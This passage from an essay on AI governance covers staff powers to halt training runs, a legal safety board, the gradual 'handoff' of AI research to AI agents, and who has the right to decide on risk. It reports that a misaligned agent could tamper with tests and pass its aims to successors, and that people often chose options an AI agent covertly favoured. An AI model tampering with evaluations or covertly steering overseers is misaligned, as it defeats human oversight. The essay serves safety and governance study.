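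For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels. Her version would be open to contractors and let a surrogate speak for the dissenter, who could remain anonymous. Anonymity would be hard to maintain in a heavily compartmentalised project because few people know about any one experiment.

Her boldest proposal would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through one designated contact. The contact would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, with a written justification due within about an hour. If 1,000 people had this power and each used it mistakenly once in ten years, there would be about 100 false alarms a year. At an hour each, they would take up roughly 1% of a year's running time, which seems a small loss. A saboteur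 could also use the power, but would soon have to explain the pause to someone senior.

A board of technical experts would make the final decision on whether to resume. Congress would give the board legal authority, and a supermajority of its members would have to accept a safety case before the project could start training a model, use it internally or give it more access. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that staff will sometimes be unable to make a convincing case, and that the project will therefore probably have to pause. A government that had set up the project to beat a rival might find a pause very hard to accept, even if the law required it.

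### What if no human knows?

All these arrangements assume that someone inside the company understands the models. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that this may soon stop being true. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents, which ends when agents build their successors without any human directing, doing, reviewing or approving the work.

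They divide the transfer into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. The transfer of the work is well advanced. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and by August 2026 it led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Review is also shifting to AI. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two records per thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of the total.

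Competition pushes companies to automate further. Anthropic says Claude's working sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing the wait could make a session up to five times as fast, and a company that kept it would fall behind one that didn't. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could pass its aims on to its successor and tamper with the tests that might reveal them. Each generation would then become more capable without behaving any better.

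Their own evidence suggests that complete handoff is not yet close. It is least advanced in decision-making, where people still set the broad direction of research and senior staff make the important decisions about training and release. When Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" a task, people still supervise, correct and approve the result, and the company found no measured area of research in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The executive summary goes beyond this evidence when it infers from the 26% figure that agents are increasingly taking over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The predicted completion date of 2027 to 2028 comes from the companies, which may be too optimistic about their own technology. Apollo, where the authors work, could gain business from the outside assessments they recommend.

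The low rate of human reading understates how much people read, since it counts dedicated safety reviews but not researchers reading an agent's work because they need it. Some of that work, however, is now too long for anyone to read. When OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, they generated text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. Nobody had to read it because software could verify the proof, but no software can verify in that way that a new model is safe to release.

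A human may also keep formal authority long after losing real control. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had covertly favoured. An executive who approves a release after reading an agent's summary of tests that other agents ran may be in much the same position. Giving the chief evaluator a veto would not help if she read the same summary.

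The paper's best proposal is for companies to test human oversight by planting flaws in their agents' work, and flawed proposals among those awaiting approval, then counting how many of these flaws people catch. If monitors caught 90% of planted flaws but reviewers recognised only half of those, 55% would get through. Airport security already tests screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their displays. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind on the people who review AI agents' work. They also want companies to list the decisions that only a human may make. Anthropic is considering such a rule but has not said which decisions it would cover.

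### Who has the right to decide

The builders' lack of a mandate also troubles William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he argues that anyone facing a high-risk decision should seek "as broad and legitimate authority" as circumstances allow, and at least include people without a conflict of interest. He doubts that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can think clearly about how it might go wrong. He was also uncomfortable that OpenAI's chief executive could overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

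One objection to outside checks is that outsiders know less than developers and act late. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, the same month the company released their successor. The government acted quickly against Fable 5, but it relied on a finding that Anthropic said much weaker models could reproduce. A legislature or a citizens' panel would probably be slower than METR and less well informed than the government.

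Saunders accepts that time and secrecy can limit consultation, but he doesn't think a general fear of leaks is reason enough to limit it. He suggests asking people about hypothetical cases before there is a secret to protect or a deadline to meet. This answers much of the objection. Outsiders are slow and poorly informed about a particular model, but they can settle months earlier, without seeing the code, how much risk the public should bear. His proposal also fits the experience of the Cambridge review board in 1976.

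Even when a limit is agreed in advance, someone still has to be able to tell whether a model meets it. Suppose a town decides to accept the grid-balancing model if it causes a blackout on no more than one winter night in 1,000. The evaluator would need about 3,000 simulated nights without a blackout to be 95% confident that the model meets this limit. She can run the simulation without a mandate from the residents, who can set the limit without understanding the model. But the result means little unless the simulated nights resemble real ones, and she would have to ask the people who run the town's grid in winter whether they do.
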